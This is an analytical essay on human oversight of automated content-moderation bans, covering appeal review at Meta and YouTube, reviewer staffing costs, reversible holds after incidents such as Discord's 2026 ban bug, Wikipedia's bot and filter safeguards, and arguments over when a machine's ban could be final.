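Ben Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee those algorithms. He argues that people can't provide the oversight they require, and that the policies do harm because supposed oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame front-line staff when it fails. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises similar comments he made about Gmail bans, where reviewers have many cases and little time.

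A flawed safeguard can still protect people. In Michigan, an error rate of 44% was terrible but much better than 93%. Green's point is that an agency with that record could also have told the public that its staff checked every accusation. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. A private platform doesn't need the public's approval for its software, but a regulator could still ask it for evidence that its oversight works.

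Good staff and a careful procedure don't guarantee that review works. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, had full-time lawyers check a random 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions. Lawyers who found a legal error wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, studied the programme using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Co-author David Ames had run the office that did the checking, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

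Lawyers' checks of judges' decisions at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often their appeals succeeded. Automation bias can't explain this, because human judges made the decisions. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, since the Board also used it to measure its own accuracy, and this conflicted with the aim of correcting errors. Every error the lawyers found made the Board look less accurate. A platform has the same conflict of interest if the team that reviews bans also produces the platform's published precision figure.

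### Who decides appeals at Meta and YouTube?

Meta gave two accounts of its appeals in March 2026. One page lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of its expert teams. Another says that people will "continue to play a key role" in such appeals. In the first, Meta promises that a person decides, but the second would also be true if people only set the policy, checked samples and took the hardest cases. Both pages show what Meta says it does, but neither shows who decided a particular appeal.

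The Next Web reports that Meta planned to hand appeals to AI and later laid off thousands of staff, including people who handled appeals. It also reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review. The layoffs make it less likely that people read every appeal carefully, and the petition suggests that many users doubt they do, but neither proves that software decides appeals alone.

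Several users say that Meta refused their appeals within minutes. If so, nobody studied years of their posts first, but a person may still have made the decision. A slow reply doesn't show that a person spent longer on the appeal. Camille Hanson waited a week for her refusal, but her appeal could have spent nearly all of that time in a queue.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review or oversight. Staff now mostly measure quality instead of deciding cases. The paper is theoretical and this is a general remark about first decisions, so it doesn't establish who decides Meta's appeals. Meta could clarify this by publishing how many appeals a person decided, how long each reviewer had the case open and how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

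YouTube faced the same suspicion in November 2025, when creators complained that it was closing channels and rejecting appeals within minutes. According to the technology site PiunikaWeb, YouTube said it had manually reviewed hundreds of the cases people were discussing online and upheld most of its decisions. It also said that many of the channels had uploaded low-effort, copied or deceptive videos in bulk.

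If that is accurate, most of the disputed terminations were correct under YouTube's rules, and a very fast rejection can be correct. But YouTube did this review after the public outcry, so it doesn't show that a person had read the original appeals. Earlier that month, YouTube had acknowledged using AI to help process them. Its staff were also reviewing the company's own decisions during a public dispute. They did overturn a small number of terminations. Because YouTube allows only one appeal per channel, some of those creators might not have regained their channels without the publicity.

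The creators' evidence has limits too. Some found signs that YouTube's support messages had passed through Sprinklr, a customer service tool with automated features, but this doesn't show who made the decisions. Screenshots of rejected appeals also fall far short of proving one creator's claim that YouTube had wrongly terminated millions of channels.

### What makes a review effective?

A reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the software's decision. They need to know which rule the user may have broken, but not the model's confidence score. If the reviewer and the software disagree, a second reviewer can decide. But as Agarwal and colleagues note, a platform's second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the first, so the two reviews aren't fully independent.

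A second AI is not necessarily more independent than a human reviewer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Agreement between models does not make human review unnecessary either. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three copies of GPT-4o classified 171 Korean comments, and people reviewed only the 28 on which the copies disagreed. This cut the human workload by 84%, but the copies were unanimously wrong on 31 of the other 143 comments. If the same process were used to impose bans, no person would review those mistakes.

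The reviewer also needs evidence the software didn't have, such as the nurse's request in Mark's case or the login record for a hijacked account. Reviewers must have time to read that evidence and the power to act on it, and Uber failed to show that its employees had both. They shouldn't need a manager's permission to reject a ban, or miss a target because one case took half an hour.

A platform can measure whether all this works by planting test cases among the real ones, some of them bans that it knows to be wrong and others that it knows to be right. Let *c* be the share of wrongful bans that reviewers reject and *m* the share of correct bans that they reject by mistake. If a share *w* of all the bans they see are wrong, the share they reject is

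*o* = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*m*

which gives

*w* = (*o* − *m*) / (*c* − *m*)

Suppose reviewers reject 8% of bans, and the test cases show that they catch 60% of the wrongful ones and mistakenly reject 2% of the correct ones. Then about 10% of the bans are wrong, and the reviewers approve roughly four wrongful bans in every 100 cases. If they rushed and caught only 30%, the share of bans they reject would fall from 8% to 4.9%, and without the test cases the company might think its software had improved.

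The calculation works only if the test cases are as hard as the real ones and reviewers can't recognise them as tests. The test cases should therefore include hijacked accounts and planted messages as well as misread jokes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having a new reviewer judge a sample of successful appeals again, without knowing the outcome, to find out what share were not real corrections.

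### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on how long they spend on each case. The estimate below uses Instagram's bans in the EU in the first half of 2025. It assumes one review per case, 900 hours of work per reviewer over the six months, and a wage of $20 an hour, which Tonneau and colleagues also use. The attorneys in Los Angeles took about four minutes per case, while research assistants who applied detailed guidelines to similar files took 14.1 minutes. These times are a reasonable guide to the difference between a hurried check and a careful one, although court files differ from Instagram accounts.

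| Bans reviewed | Cases | Reviewers at 10 seconds | At 4 minutes | At 14.1 minutes | Six months' wages at 14.1 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.7 million | 135 | 3,200 | 11,400 | $205 million |
| All that users appealed | 11.9 million | 37 | 880 | 3,100 | $56 million |
| All except account integrity | 6.5 million | 20 | 480 | 1,700 | $31 million |
| Appealed, except account integrity | 3.4 million | 10 | 250 | 890 | $16 million |

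Excluding account integrity bans, many of which presumably hit fake accounts, carefully reviewing every ban would take about 800 more people than carefully reviewing only appeals. Their wages would come to about $15 million every six months, before training, management and offices. Staffing small languages would add to the cost, because a reviewer who works in Maltese can't take Polish cases when there are few Maltese ones.

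Reviewers find more mistakes per hour by checking only appeals than by checking every ban if wrongly banned users appeal more often than others. Users appealed about half of these bans. If 70% of the wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers caught 60% of the mistakes they saw, reviewing appeals would restore 42% of the wrongly banned accounts. Reviewing every ban before it took effect would protect 60% of those accounts, and their owners would lose nothing.

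The additional reviewers could instead look for violations that the software has missed. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who check the tweets most likely to be hateful and widely seen. With the staff that Twitter reported, they would have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. If a platform with a fixed budget assigns reviewers to protect wrongly banned users, it therefore has fewer to protect people under attack. But a platform could increase its budget. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

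### The people who do the reviewing

Many reviewers work for contractors and check hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each. These conditions affect users as well as the workers, which is partly why Griffin and Stallman prefer a smaller, better-paid team. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, which would spare people some of the worst work. But the remaining staff might then spend more of their time on appeals over child abuse, threats and exploitation, so they would need more time per case and more support than reviewers have now.

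Saving reviewers' jobs is not in itself a reason to have them decide bans. Crootof and colleagues call keeping humans in the process to preserve their jobs the "warm body" role, and warn that it puts the worker's interests ahead of those of the people the system affects. A reviewer who makes worse decisions than the software should be given other work.

But a platform can also make good reviewers look bad, or teach them to review badly. If a moderator rejects a ban and the user later threatens someone, the company may hear about it from a journalist or the police. If the moderator approves a wrongful ban, the user often has no way to reach anyone at the company. Reviewers who learn that wrongly rejecting a ban is more likely to get them into trouble will approve bans when in doubt, however much time they have.

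## How can sanctions be made reversible?

In the spring of 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned thousands of users, who stayed banned even after human reviewers cleared them. Discord's software compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Harmless images sometimes match, so a member of staff checks each flagged image, and the software should only pause the user's uploads in the meantime. A bug turned the pause into a ban and stopped the ban from lifting automatically when reviewers cleared the user, according to a Discord statement that forum user donn reproduces in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*.

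A Discord bug wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, then about 200 more in one weekend. The images that triggered the bans included chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. One user said that Discord had treated a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account, according to Dellinger (2026), *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*. Discord publicly admitted the bug on 7 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). Its co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy apologised and said that everyone affected had their account back. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* notes that a community note on the company's post disputed this.

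Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug banned roughly one in 24,000. It banned an average of 130 to 240 people a day, depending on when in May it began, and only about 100 a day on the final weekend, so the number of bans did not reveal the problem. Discord probably noticed because that weekend's victims had all posted grids and could compare their cases in public. It would have found the bug much earlier if it had compared the list of users its reviewers had cleared with the list of users still banned, and treated any name on both for more than an hour as an emergency.

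A platform has to test reversing a sanction as carefully as it tests imposing one. Before each software update, it can open a test account, upload a harmless image that it knows will match, have a reviewer clear it, and check that the account can post again. It can also limit what each part of the system can do. If the program that places holds can only impose sanctions with an end date, a bug in it can at worst produce a hold that expires.

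Restoring an account also does little good if the cause of the ban remains. In September, Donald Trump's network Truth Social told Bureaucracy Times, a small website about federal bureaucracy, that its bot detector had banned the site by mistake. The site posted the explanation, and 60 seconds later Truth Social banned it again with an identical email, according to the site's article *Truth Social Said Its Bot Detector Mistakenly Banned Us* (2026). This is only the site's version of events, but such a fault is plausible. When a reviewer overrules the software, the platform has to record the correction where the software checks for it.

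### Holds and read-only mode

A hold on posting leaves the account, its archive and its followers in place. The user still loses any posts or sales they would have made in the meantime, and the hold comes too late to protect people who have already read a threat or paid a fraudster.

A platform can place a hold on fairly weak evidence. Suppose an innocent shop loses €50 for every hour on hold, while a real fraudster would take €450 an hour from customers. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the hold does more good than harm when

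450*p* > 50(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 10%. Nobody should lose an account permanently on a 10% suspicion. The calculation also assumes that every hour costs the shop the same. A shop may survive a lost afternoon but not a lost month, so a longer hold needs stronger evidence.

How long a hold lasts depends on how many reviewers there are. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, software flagged 9,725 of them, and about half of those were innocent. At 14.1 minutes per case, 50 reviewers would need nearly six working days to check them all. If new flags came in faster than the reviewers could check them, the queue would never clear.

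The platform can reduce the damage by pausing only the activity under suspicion. In an article about how it treats teenagers, Discord (2024) gives the example of someone who posts a forbidden image. Discord can temporarily stop them from posting images while still letting them talk to friends, join voice chats and play games.

Read-only mode goes further, because the user can't post anything. They can still read messages, look up contacts and follow their groups, which preserves much of the account's value for someone who uses it to stay in touch. It preserves much less for people who earn their living by posting. It also lets a stalker keep watching their target and a hijacker read the owner's private messages. A platform that suspects either should lock the person out completely until it has investigated.

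### Penalties that expire

Discord gives teenage users time-outs for bullying. The first violation brings a notice and the removal of the post. The second adds a set number of hours in read-only mode, and later ones bring longer time-outs, up to a year's suspension. A Discord policy specialist argues that a 14-year-old who is suspended for a year will be a different person at 15. Discord gives no second chances for imminent threats of physical harm, and has zero tolerance for violent extremism and content that sexualises children.

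Discord's *Remediation* says penalties should match the severity of the violation and leave users a way back to good standing. The Oversight Board wants Meta to use time-bound suspensions.

The main advantage of an end date is that the suspension expires even if nobody reads the appeal, whereas a permanent ban stays in place until someone at the company acts. But a dangerous user will also come back if staff are late to extend the suspension. Fraudsters may accept a 30-day suspension as a routine part of doing business, so a platform has to make repeat suspensions much longer.

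An expiry date doesn't help much if it is far off. In an unverified comment on donn's post, one user says that Discord restricted their account for a year for "spamming" after they tried to join a server, and that it automatically rejected their appeal.

### Hiding, and deleting later

Hiding a post protects other users just as well as erasing it, but the platform has to pay to store it. Keeping private messages instead of erasing them also puts the user and everyone they have written to at risk, because hackers can steal the messages.

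A platform that intends to delete a banned user's data eventually has to decide how long to wait. Under the DSA, users have six months to appeal, as Discord tells affected users. If they then go to an outside body, it normally has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex disputes. Keeping the data for a year would cover most of these cases. It would also have covered Mark, the San Francisco father, who learned the result of the police investigation ten months after his ban.

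The countdown to deletion should stop while an appeal is open. In a post on Discord's support forum, *Wrongfully Suspended Discord Account, No Human Review of Appeals*, a user describes sending more than 20 requests for help and hearing nothing from the safety team for 14 days as the automatic deletion date approached. If this is accurate, nothing required Discord to answer the appeal before that date.

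During the wait, the platform can let the user download their data. The user then keeps their photographs and address book even if the appeal fails, though they may still lose their audience. Downloads have to exclude the disputed material, or a person who uploaded stolen intimate images could retrieve them. A fraudster might also use the download to recover a list of victims, and a hijacker could take the account owner's archive. The platform should therefore check who is requesting the download, and it may have to leave out other people's contact details.

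### Putting an account back together

When Discord grants an appeal, it removes the violation and every penalty that resulted from it, according to its *How You Can Appeal Our Actions*. Other violations can still restrict the account. Keeping those restrictions is reasonable if the platform also recalculates any that the cancelled violation made longer. On Facebook, a seventh strike stops a user from posting for one day and an eighth for three days. If Meta cancels one of the first six strikes as a mistake, the eighth becomes the seventh, and the user should get two of the three days back.

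An account also consists of connections that a platform can easily lose if it doesn't save them at the time of the ban.

| What the user lost | What the platform can do | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Hide the account without removing it from people's lists | Followers who have lost the habit of visiting |
| Username and web address | Reserve both for as long as an appeal is possible | Links that other sites have taken down |
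| Group memberships and moderator roles | Save a list on the day of the ban and restore from it | Roles that somebody else has since filled |
| Place in recommendations and search | Return the account to its level before the ban | Rankings on outside search engines |

Recommendations are the hardest of these to repair. The software that ranks posts relies on recent activity, and an account that has been silent for a month has none. The platform can exclude the silent period from the ranking, or promote the account for a while after it returns. Promotion takes some attention away from other creators, but each loses very little.

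If the page of an account on hold says that the account doesn't exist, followers may assume that the owner has left. A message that the account is temporarily unavailable keeps more followers and doesn't reveal the accusation. After a mistaken hold, the platform could offer to tell followers that the account is back, though someone cleared of a child abuse allegation may prefer that it say nothing.

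### A group without its owner

If the owner of a Facebook group breaks the rules, the platform can remove the owner but keep the group, so that the members keep their posts and stay in contact with each other. To do this, the platform freezes new posts for a few days, tells the members that the group needs someone to run it, and appoints an existing moderator or a long-standing member whom the others accept.

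Replacing a banned group owner gives rivals a new reason to get owners banned. Someone who wants control of a group with a million members could plant prohibited material by sending it to the owner, then volunteer as the replacement. The replacement should therefore be only a caretaker until the owner has run out of appeals, with no power to delete the archive, rename the group or expel the old moderators.

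Members of a support group may also have confided in an owner they trusted. They need a chance to leave and take their posts with them before a stranger takes over and can read everything. Some groups also exist to break the rules. If members join a group to trade stolen images, a new owner won't reform it, and the platform should close it after preserving the evidence.

Platforms have less experience penalizing groups than penalizing individuals. *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users*, an article in the technology newsletter *Platformer*, reports firsthand on a meeting where Discord's safety staff discussed whether their new warning system for individuals could also work for whole servers. A warning to a server at least gives its innocent members time to replace a bad moderator or save what they need.

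### How Wikipedia keeps its mistakes repairable

When a Wikipedia article is deleted, every version of it disappears from public view, but administrators can still read it and restore it. The site logs each deletion. Editors can propose deleting a page that they think obviously doesn't belong, and an administrator may delete it if nobody objects within seven days. Afterwards, any editor can have it restored just by asking, according to Wikipedia's deletion policy. If the community discussed the page before deleting it, an objector has to request a review, which normally takes seven days. In the policy, Wikipedia commits only to keeping deleted pages in its database "at least temporarily".

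Wikipedia's bots mostly edit text, and any editor can undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version. Wikipedia's bot policy generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because their operators can't foresee every mistake. Bots may revert vandalism if the community has agreed to a rate of false positives. Each bot has a named operator, who must repair any damage it does.

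Some Wikipedia bots have administrators' powers. Only an administrator may run one, the community must approve its task first, and the operator must shut it down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. Wikipedia also uses edit filters, which check an edit before the site saves it and can warn the editor or refuse the edit. The filter software can also block accounts, but in 2024 Wikipedia's edit filter documentation listed that function as unavailable on the English-language site.

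Wikipedia's errors are easier to repair than Instagram's. A reverted sentence stays in the page history, where thousands of people can see it and judge whether the bot was right. Strangers can't check a ban imposed over private messages. A wrongful revert also doesn't usually cost anyone their income, though a newcomer may give up if a bot rejects their first contribution. Social media companies can't be as open, but they could adopt Wikipedia's rule that software gets destructive powers only for a specific task, after a trial, and with a named person responsible for it.

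### Limits on the software

Reversible sanctions still do a lot of damage if software imposes them on the wrong people faster than staff can notice. Wikipedia's bots normally make no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and its bot policy asks operators to run them slowly enough for people to review the edits when necessary.

A platform could cap bans in the same way. Meta terminated 6.5 million Instagram accounts in the EU in half a year, or about 1,500 an hour, not counting those terminated under its account integrity rules. Suppose it capped these bans at 3,000 an hour and a faulty update then flagged 15,000 an hour. After ten hours, the software would have banned 30,000 accounts instead of 150,000. The other 120,000 would be on hold and unable to post, because spam attacks also come in waves and letting the excess accounts through would help the spammers.

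A cap on the total wouldn't have caught Discord's bug, which banned only a few people an hour. It also wouldn't catch a model that suddenly misread Maltese, since there are too few Maltese speakers to affect the total much. Separate caps for each language and rule would catch more of these faults but also produce more false alarms.

The platform can also check a random sample of bans each day and stop automatic bans when too many are wrong. This is safer than relying on appeals, because appeals arrive late and a spammer with thousands of accounts could file enough of them to trigger the stop. For example, reviewers might examine 200 of each day's bans, normally find that 2% are wrong, and stop the system if they find 11 or more mistakes. At the usual error rate, they would stop it needlessly about once in 400 days. If the error rate rose to 8%, they would have a 93% chance of stopping it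 on the first day. The check depends on reviewers recognising mistakes, and it would miss an error that affects only one ban in a thousand.

Wikipedia's filter software has an emergency stop of this type, which measures the share of recent actions that a filter has matched. The stop is still in the May 2026 copy of the code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*. In 2017 it failed on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia. A filter had matched 12% of actions, above the 5% limit, and its settings page listed it as automatically disabled, but it kept refusing edits every minute. The site received no edits from new or anonymous users for almost a month, according to *Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled*, a report on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's engineers track faults.

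This is probably because the stop covers only severe actions. According to a later discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a filter over the limit loses powers such as blocking users or removing their rights, while the software treats warnings and refusals differently. This design makes sense for social media too, since a faulty system should lose the power to ban users before it loses the power to hide posts. But people have to know what "disabled" means, and someone has to check that the filter really is disabled in that sense, just as someone at Discord had to check that cleared users could log in.

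New models should start with little power. Automoderator, a tool that reverts suspicious Wikipedia edits, lets each language community decide whether and how to use it. In November 2025, engineers preparing to offer a new model warned several communities that the update would switch the tool off until a local administrator set it up again. They advised communities that chose the new model to start with a threshold of 0.99, which would limit reverts to the edits with the highest risk scores, and to lower it gradually while checking for false positives. Administrators could also check how the model had scored past edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator* records that the Ukrainian community had already turned the tool off after reviewing the older model's mistakes. After a technical problem, the engineers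 postponed the release to January to avoid the December holidays.

A commercial platform can first run a new model without letting it impose sanctions, and compare its verdicts with the old model's. It can then let the new model decide 1% of cases, and wait long enough for appeals to come in before giving it more. Rare languages and unusual situations may not appear in that 1%, so the platform has to add such cases deliberately.

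Erasing an account or a large group should need a second approval. If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrongful deletions and err independently, only 16% get past both, but if the second reviewer follows the first, 40% still do. The second should therefore read the case without seeing the first verdict, and preferably after the user has replied.

### Material that a platform can't keep or put back

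Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in most countries, so a platform can't leave it in a hidden folder for the user to collect after an appeal. But since 2024, American law has required companies to preserve such material for a year after they report it to NCMEC, in a secure place with strict limits on which staff can see it. Companies that remove terrorist content under an EU regulation must keep it for six months, partly so that they can put it back if a complaint succeeds.

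The best approach is to seal the disputed files and treat the rest of the account separately. The user can't open the sealed files, but a specialist can examine them again if new evidence arrives. Mark could then have kept his email and family photos while the police investigated a few pictures. The platform should warn the user before the retention period ends, because it then erases all the evidence, including any that might clear the user. Wikipedia makes a similar exception with oversight, its strongest form of deletion, which hides text even from ordinary administrators.

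The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased and forbids companies to keep it longer than they need it, so a platform can't store every banned account forever in case the user appeals. But the GDPR makes an exception for data that someone needs for a legal claim, and a user with such a claim can ask the company to keep their data. The simplest solution is to let banned users choose between keeping their data for an appeal and erasing it early. The platform has to confirm the user's identity first, or someone who hijacked the account could have the owner's data erased.

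Other people have rights in the data too. If a banned user uploaded a stolen intimate image, the person in it may want every copy deleted immediately, whatever the uploader says in an appeal. The platform may have to temporarily keep one sealed copy for the police, but it shouldn't keep the image in an account that it might restore by mistake.

### When waiting helps the wrong person

An offender who learns of an investigation can delete messages, warn accomplices or persuade a victim to move to another app. A platform can prevent much of this by preserving the evidence and freezing the account before notifying the user. In a few cases the police will also ask it to delay the notice. A delay protects the investigation but also leaves an innocent user uninformed, so it needs an end date that only a named person can extend.

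A hold can't stop someone from opening a new account, but a permanently banned offender can open one just as easily. Platforms can look for the same device or phone number, though a strict search also flags relatives who share a computer.

A hold can also become a ban without anyone deciding to ban the user. This may happen because the review queue is too long, or because the company saves money by leaving difficult cases until the user gives up. Every hold therefore needs a deadline. For most accusations, the account should reopen when the deadline passes, with only the disputed post still hidden. For credible threats or child abuse, it would be reckless to reopen an account because staff were busy, so someone should have to extend the hold, give the user a reason and let them appeal against the extension.

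Short holds can add up as well. If false reports trigger a 24-hour hold every other day, the victim is silenced for half the month, although no single hold looks serious. The platform should count the total time an account has spent on hold over the year. Once that reaches, say, seven days, the software should not be able to freeze the account again until a person has looked at why the holds keep happening.

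## Which sanctions, if any, could a machine make final?

When Twitter's moderators went home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the company gave more of their work to software but promised never to suspend anyone permanently on the software's decision alone. Twitter said automated systems can lack the context its staff bring, Social Media Today reported. The software could still remove posts and suspend accounts temporarily, and the EFF credited Twitter for not letting it impose permanent suspensions without human review.

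Twitter let its software act on its own, but its decisions were not final. People hold roughly four views on when a machine's decision should be final, with no appeal to a person.

### Never

Neumann and colleagues would let language models only assist human decisions, so they come closest to ruling out any sanction that a machine makes final. York and McSherry also want people to decide appeals.

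The best argument for this view is that somebody has to be able to notice a mistake. If a model misreads a user's dialect and bans her, she may be the only person who knows the ban was wrong. A company that makes the ban final has decided in advance not to listen to her. No one can ask the model to justify itself and discipline it for a poor answer either, as they could with an employee.

Under a rule that AI moderators never impose irreversible sanctions without human review, people would need to review only the bans that users contest. That would make the rule more practical for large platforms, which close many accounts, because most spammers don't appeal. But someone who runs 100,000 fake accounts could write a program that appeals for all of them, leaving reviewers less time for people like Camille Hanson.

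### Only when little is at stake

Griffin and Stallman, writing on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, want banned users to be able to appeal to a person, but would consider an exception for spam and duplicate accounts. The Santa Clara Principles let companies act against spam without notifying the user. Neither text says that software should make the final decision on spammers, but a user who gets no notice and can't reach a person has little chance to appeal.

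Under the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), platforms don't have to give bulk spammers reasons for a ban, but even spammers can challenge one in court. Strictly speaking, no ban in the EU is therefore final, though hardly anyone would sue to recover a day-old account.

This view directs reviewers to the cases where their time does the most good. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which cases are low-stakes. If the software's "spam" label is enough to decide that, a user whose account is mislabeled loses both the account and the human review that could have caught the mistake. The platform should instead rely on facts that don't depend on the accusation, such as the account's age, whether other people have replied to its messages, and whether it runs a group or a shop. Even those facts can mislead, because an account with only six contacts may hold someone's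 only messages from a parent who has died.

### Whenever the machine is more accurate

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law should sometimes require AI where it outperforms people, and sometimes prohibit human intervention. She finds it odd that lawmakers insist most firmly on a human when the stakes are highest, because that is where human error does the most damage. Her best example is aviation, where airliners may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) describes a related proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a better one, whether a person or a machine makes it.

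Human review can make things worse. Suppose software bans 10,000 users, 200 of them wrongly, and reviewers then check every ban. They reverse half of the wrongful bans but also 5% of the correct ones. This corrects 100 mistakes and adds 490, raising the total from 200 to 590. If all mistakes were equally bad, the platform would do better without the reviewers.

Which kind of error is worse depends on the accusation. A platform can catch a spammer again the next time he sends spam, but a shop that closed during a wrongful ban may never reopen. If the 490 were stalkers, letting them stay might well be worse than the wrongful bans.

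Platforms already compare AI's accuracy with people's to decide when AI should act first. Roblox (2025), a gaming platform popular with children, says it uses AI only where AI does significantly better than people at scale, both in avoiding wrongful flags and in catching violations. Its users send 6.1 billion chat messages a day, which it says would take hundreds of thousands of moderators to check. But neither Roblox nor Meta claims that an accurate AI should also make the final decision. Roblox still relies on people for appeals, rare cases and complex investigations, and Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against bans.

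One reason is that machines may no longer outperform people in the hardest cases. Roblox employee Heikinheimo says in PC Gamer's *Humans still surpass machines* that machines are more consistent when abuse is obvious, but that people can still do better with borderline cases and with rare ones that have little training data. Roblox has improved its voice system a lot since the first version, so people's advantage in these cases may have shrunk.

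"More accurate than people" is also hard to define when people disagree. Roblox considers its moderators consistent enough if at least 80% of their labels agree. Where a rule only just meets that standard, a model's score depends partly on whose labels the company treats as correct. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) also argues that flaws in human judgement don't by themselves justify using a machine, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

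The biggest problem with the argument is that it compares a machine with a person who sees the same post, when a platform can use the machine first and then a person who has heard from the user. Even a model that judges photographs better than every reviewer can't detect from the photographs alone that a nurse asked for them. Lobel herself wants comparisons to include how easily people can detect each side's failures and how well each side improves, and final bans do badly on both. Roblox adds successfully appealed decisions to its training data, and a company that hears no appeals would lose that source of corrections.

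### Whenever the system passes an audit

A platform could declare the highest error rate it will accept, let outsiders test the system against it, and allow final bans as long as the system passes, rather than check individual verdicts. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, Huq argues that people should have a claim to a well-calibrated instrument rather than to a correct decision in each case. He points out that individual appeals can even add errors. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low but deserved grades, and flawed human reviewers give in, the grades become less accurate overall. On a social network, the equivalent of those parents might be famous creators who know someone at the company.

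Final bans can wrongly exclude far fewer users than bans open to appeal if their error rate is low enough. Suppose one platform makes 100,000 final bans with a proven error rate of 0.1%, and another makes 100,000 bans with an error rate of 10% but allows appeals that reinstate 42% of the innocent users. The first permanently excludes 100 innocent users and the second 5,800. A user who didn't know whether they would be wrongly banned should prefer the first platform, even though it allows no appeals.

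But a platform can be accurate and also hear appeals. Huq himself says that review should not focus *solely* on individual cases. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions as well as system-wide rules. Meta terminated 6.5 million Instagram accounts in half a year for reasons other than account integrity. If 0.1% of those terminations were mistakes, 6,500 innocent users would have lost their accounts, and a successful audit of the system would not restore them.

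An average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. According to leaked documents cited by the EFF, Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Such a system could pass a worldwide audit if the sample contained few Arabic posts.

The audit also needs a numerical threshold to test against. Mark Zuckerberg promised in January 2025 that Meta's filters would require "much higher confidence" before they took down content, according to Kayyali's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025). That promise sets no threshold, so an audit couldn't show that Meta had broken it. The Santa Clara Principles don't set one either, though they encourage outside audits and ask companies to publish accuracy rates by language. They also keep human review on appeal, so they don't support final bans even by an audited system.

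### Does urgency justify a final decision?

Roblox blocks forbidden text within milliseconds and assesses voice chat within 15 seconds in eight languages, which no human reviewer could do. Supporters of automation reasonably conclude that if a threat or scam does its damage in minutes, software has to act before anyone can review the case.

The need to stop harm quickly is a good argument for letting software act alone, but not for making its decision final, because hiding a post or freezing an account stops the harm as quickly as deletion does.

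If a person has already confirmed an offender's first ban, software could close any new accounts the offender opens without a fresh review. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta closed several accounts linked to the man who had threatened the journalist, two of which had also targeted her. Neither holding nor deleting an account stops its owner from opening another, so protecting the target depends on acting quickly against each new one.

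The software would then have to be right about both the original ban and the link between the accounts. If 5% of the original bans are wrong and 2% of the links are wrong, and the errors are independent, then 6.9% of the follow-up bans are wrong (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). In 2019 Twitter told the Daily Caller News Foundation that its automated system for ban evasion had mistakenly caught the account of the film *Unplanned*. Some users told the Oversight Board that Meta had banned them a second time for opening a new account after the first ban, and if the first ban was a mistake, the second was in substance a mistake too.

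Software could safely close a new and nearly empty account straight away if it appears to belong to a banned user, as long as a successful appeal against the original ban also cancels the second one. An older account with its own history needs its own review, because it might belong to someone else, such as the banned user's sister.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple model shows how rare mistakes would have to be for a platform to save money by skipping review, counting users' losses as well as its own. The amounts are invented for illustration.

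Suppose software has flagged an account. The platform can impose a final ban, or it can put the account on hold and have someone review the case. Let *e* be the chance that the user is innocent, *L* the loss from a wrongful final ban, *H* the loss from a wrongful hold, *r* the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, and *c* the cost of a review.

A final ban costs *eL* on average. The hold and review cost *c* for the reviewer's time, *eH* for the harm done by the hold, and *e*(1 − *r*)*L* for the mistakes that the reviewer misses. The final ban is therefore cheaper only if

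*eL* < *c* + *eH* + *e*(1 − *r*)*L*

which simplifies to

*e*(*rL* − *H*) < *c*

| Account | *L* | *H* | *r* | *c* | A final ban is cheaper if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established user, perfect reviewers | €2,000 | €20 | 1 | €2 | about 0.1% |
| Established user, reviewers who catch half the mistakes | €2,000 | €20 | 0.5 | €2 | about 0.2% |
| Throwaway account, perfect reviewers | €5 | €0 | 1 | €2 | 40% |

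A platform could skip human review for the established user only if the software were wrong less than once in 1,000 bans, or less than once in about 500 if the reviewers are mediocre. No platform has published evidence of such a low error rate for permanent bans of real people. For the throwaway account, the platform could skip review even if more than a third of the bans were wrong.

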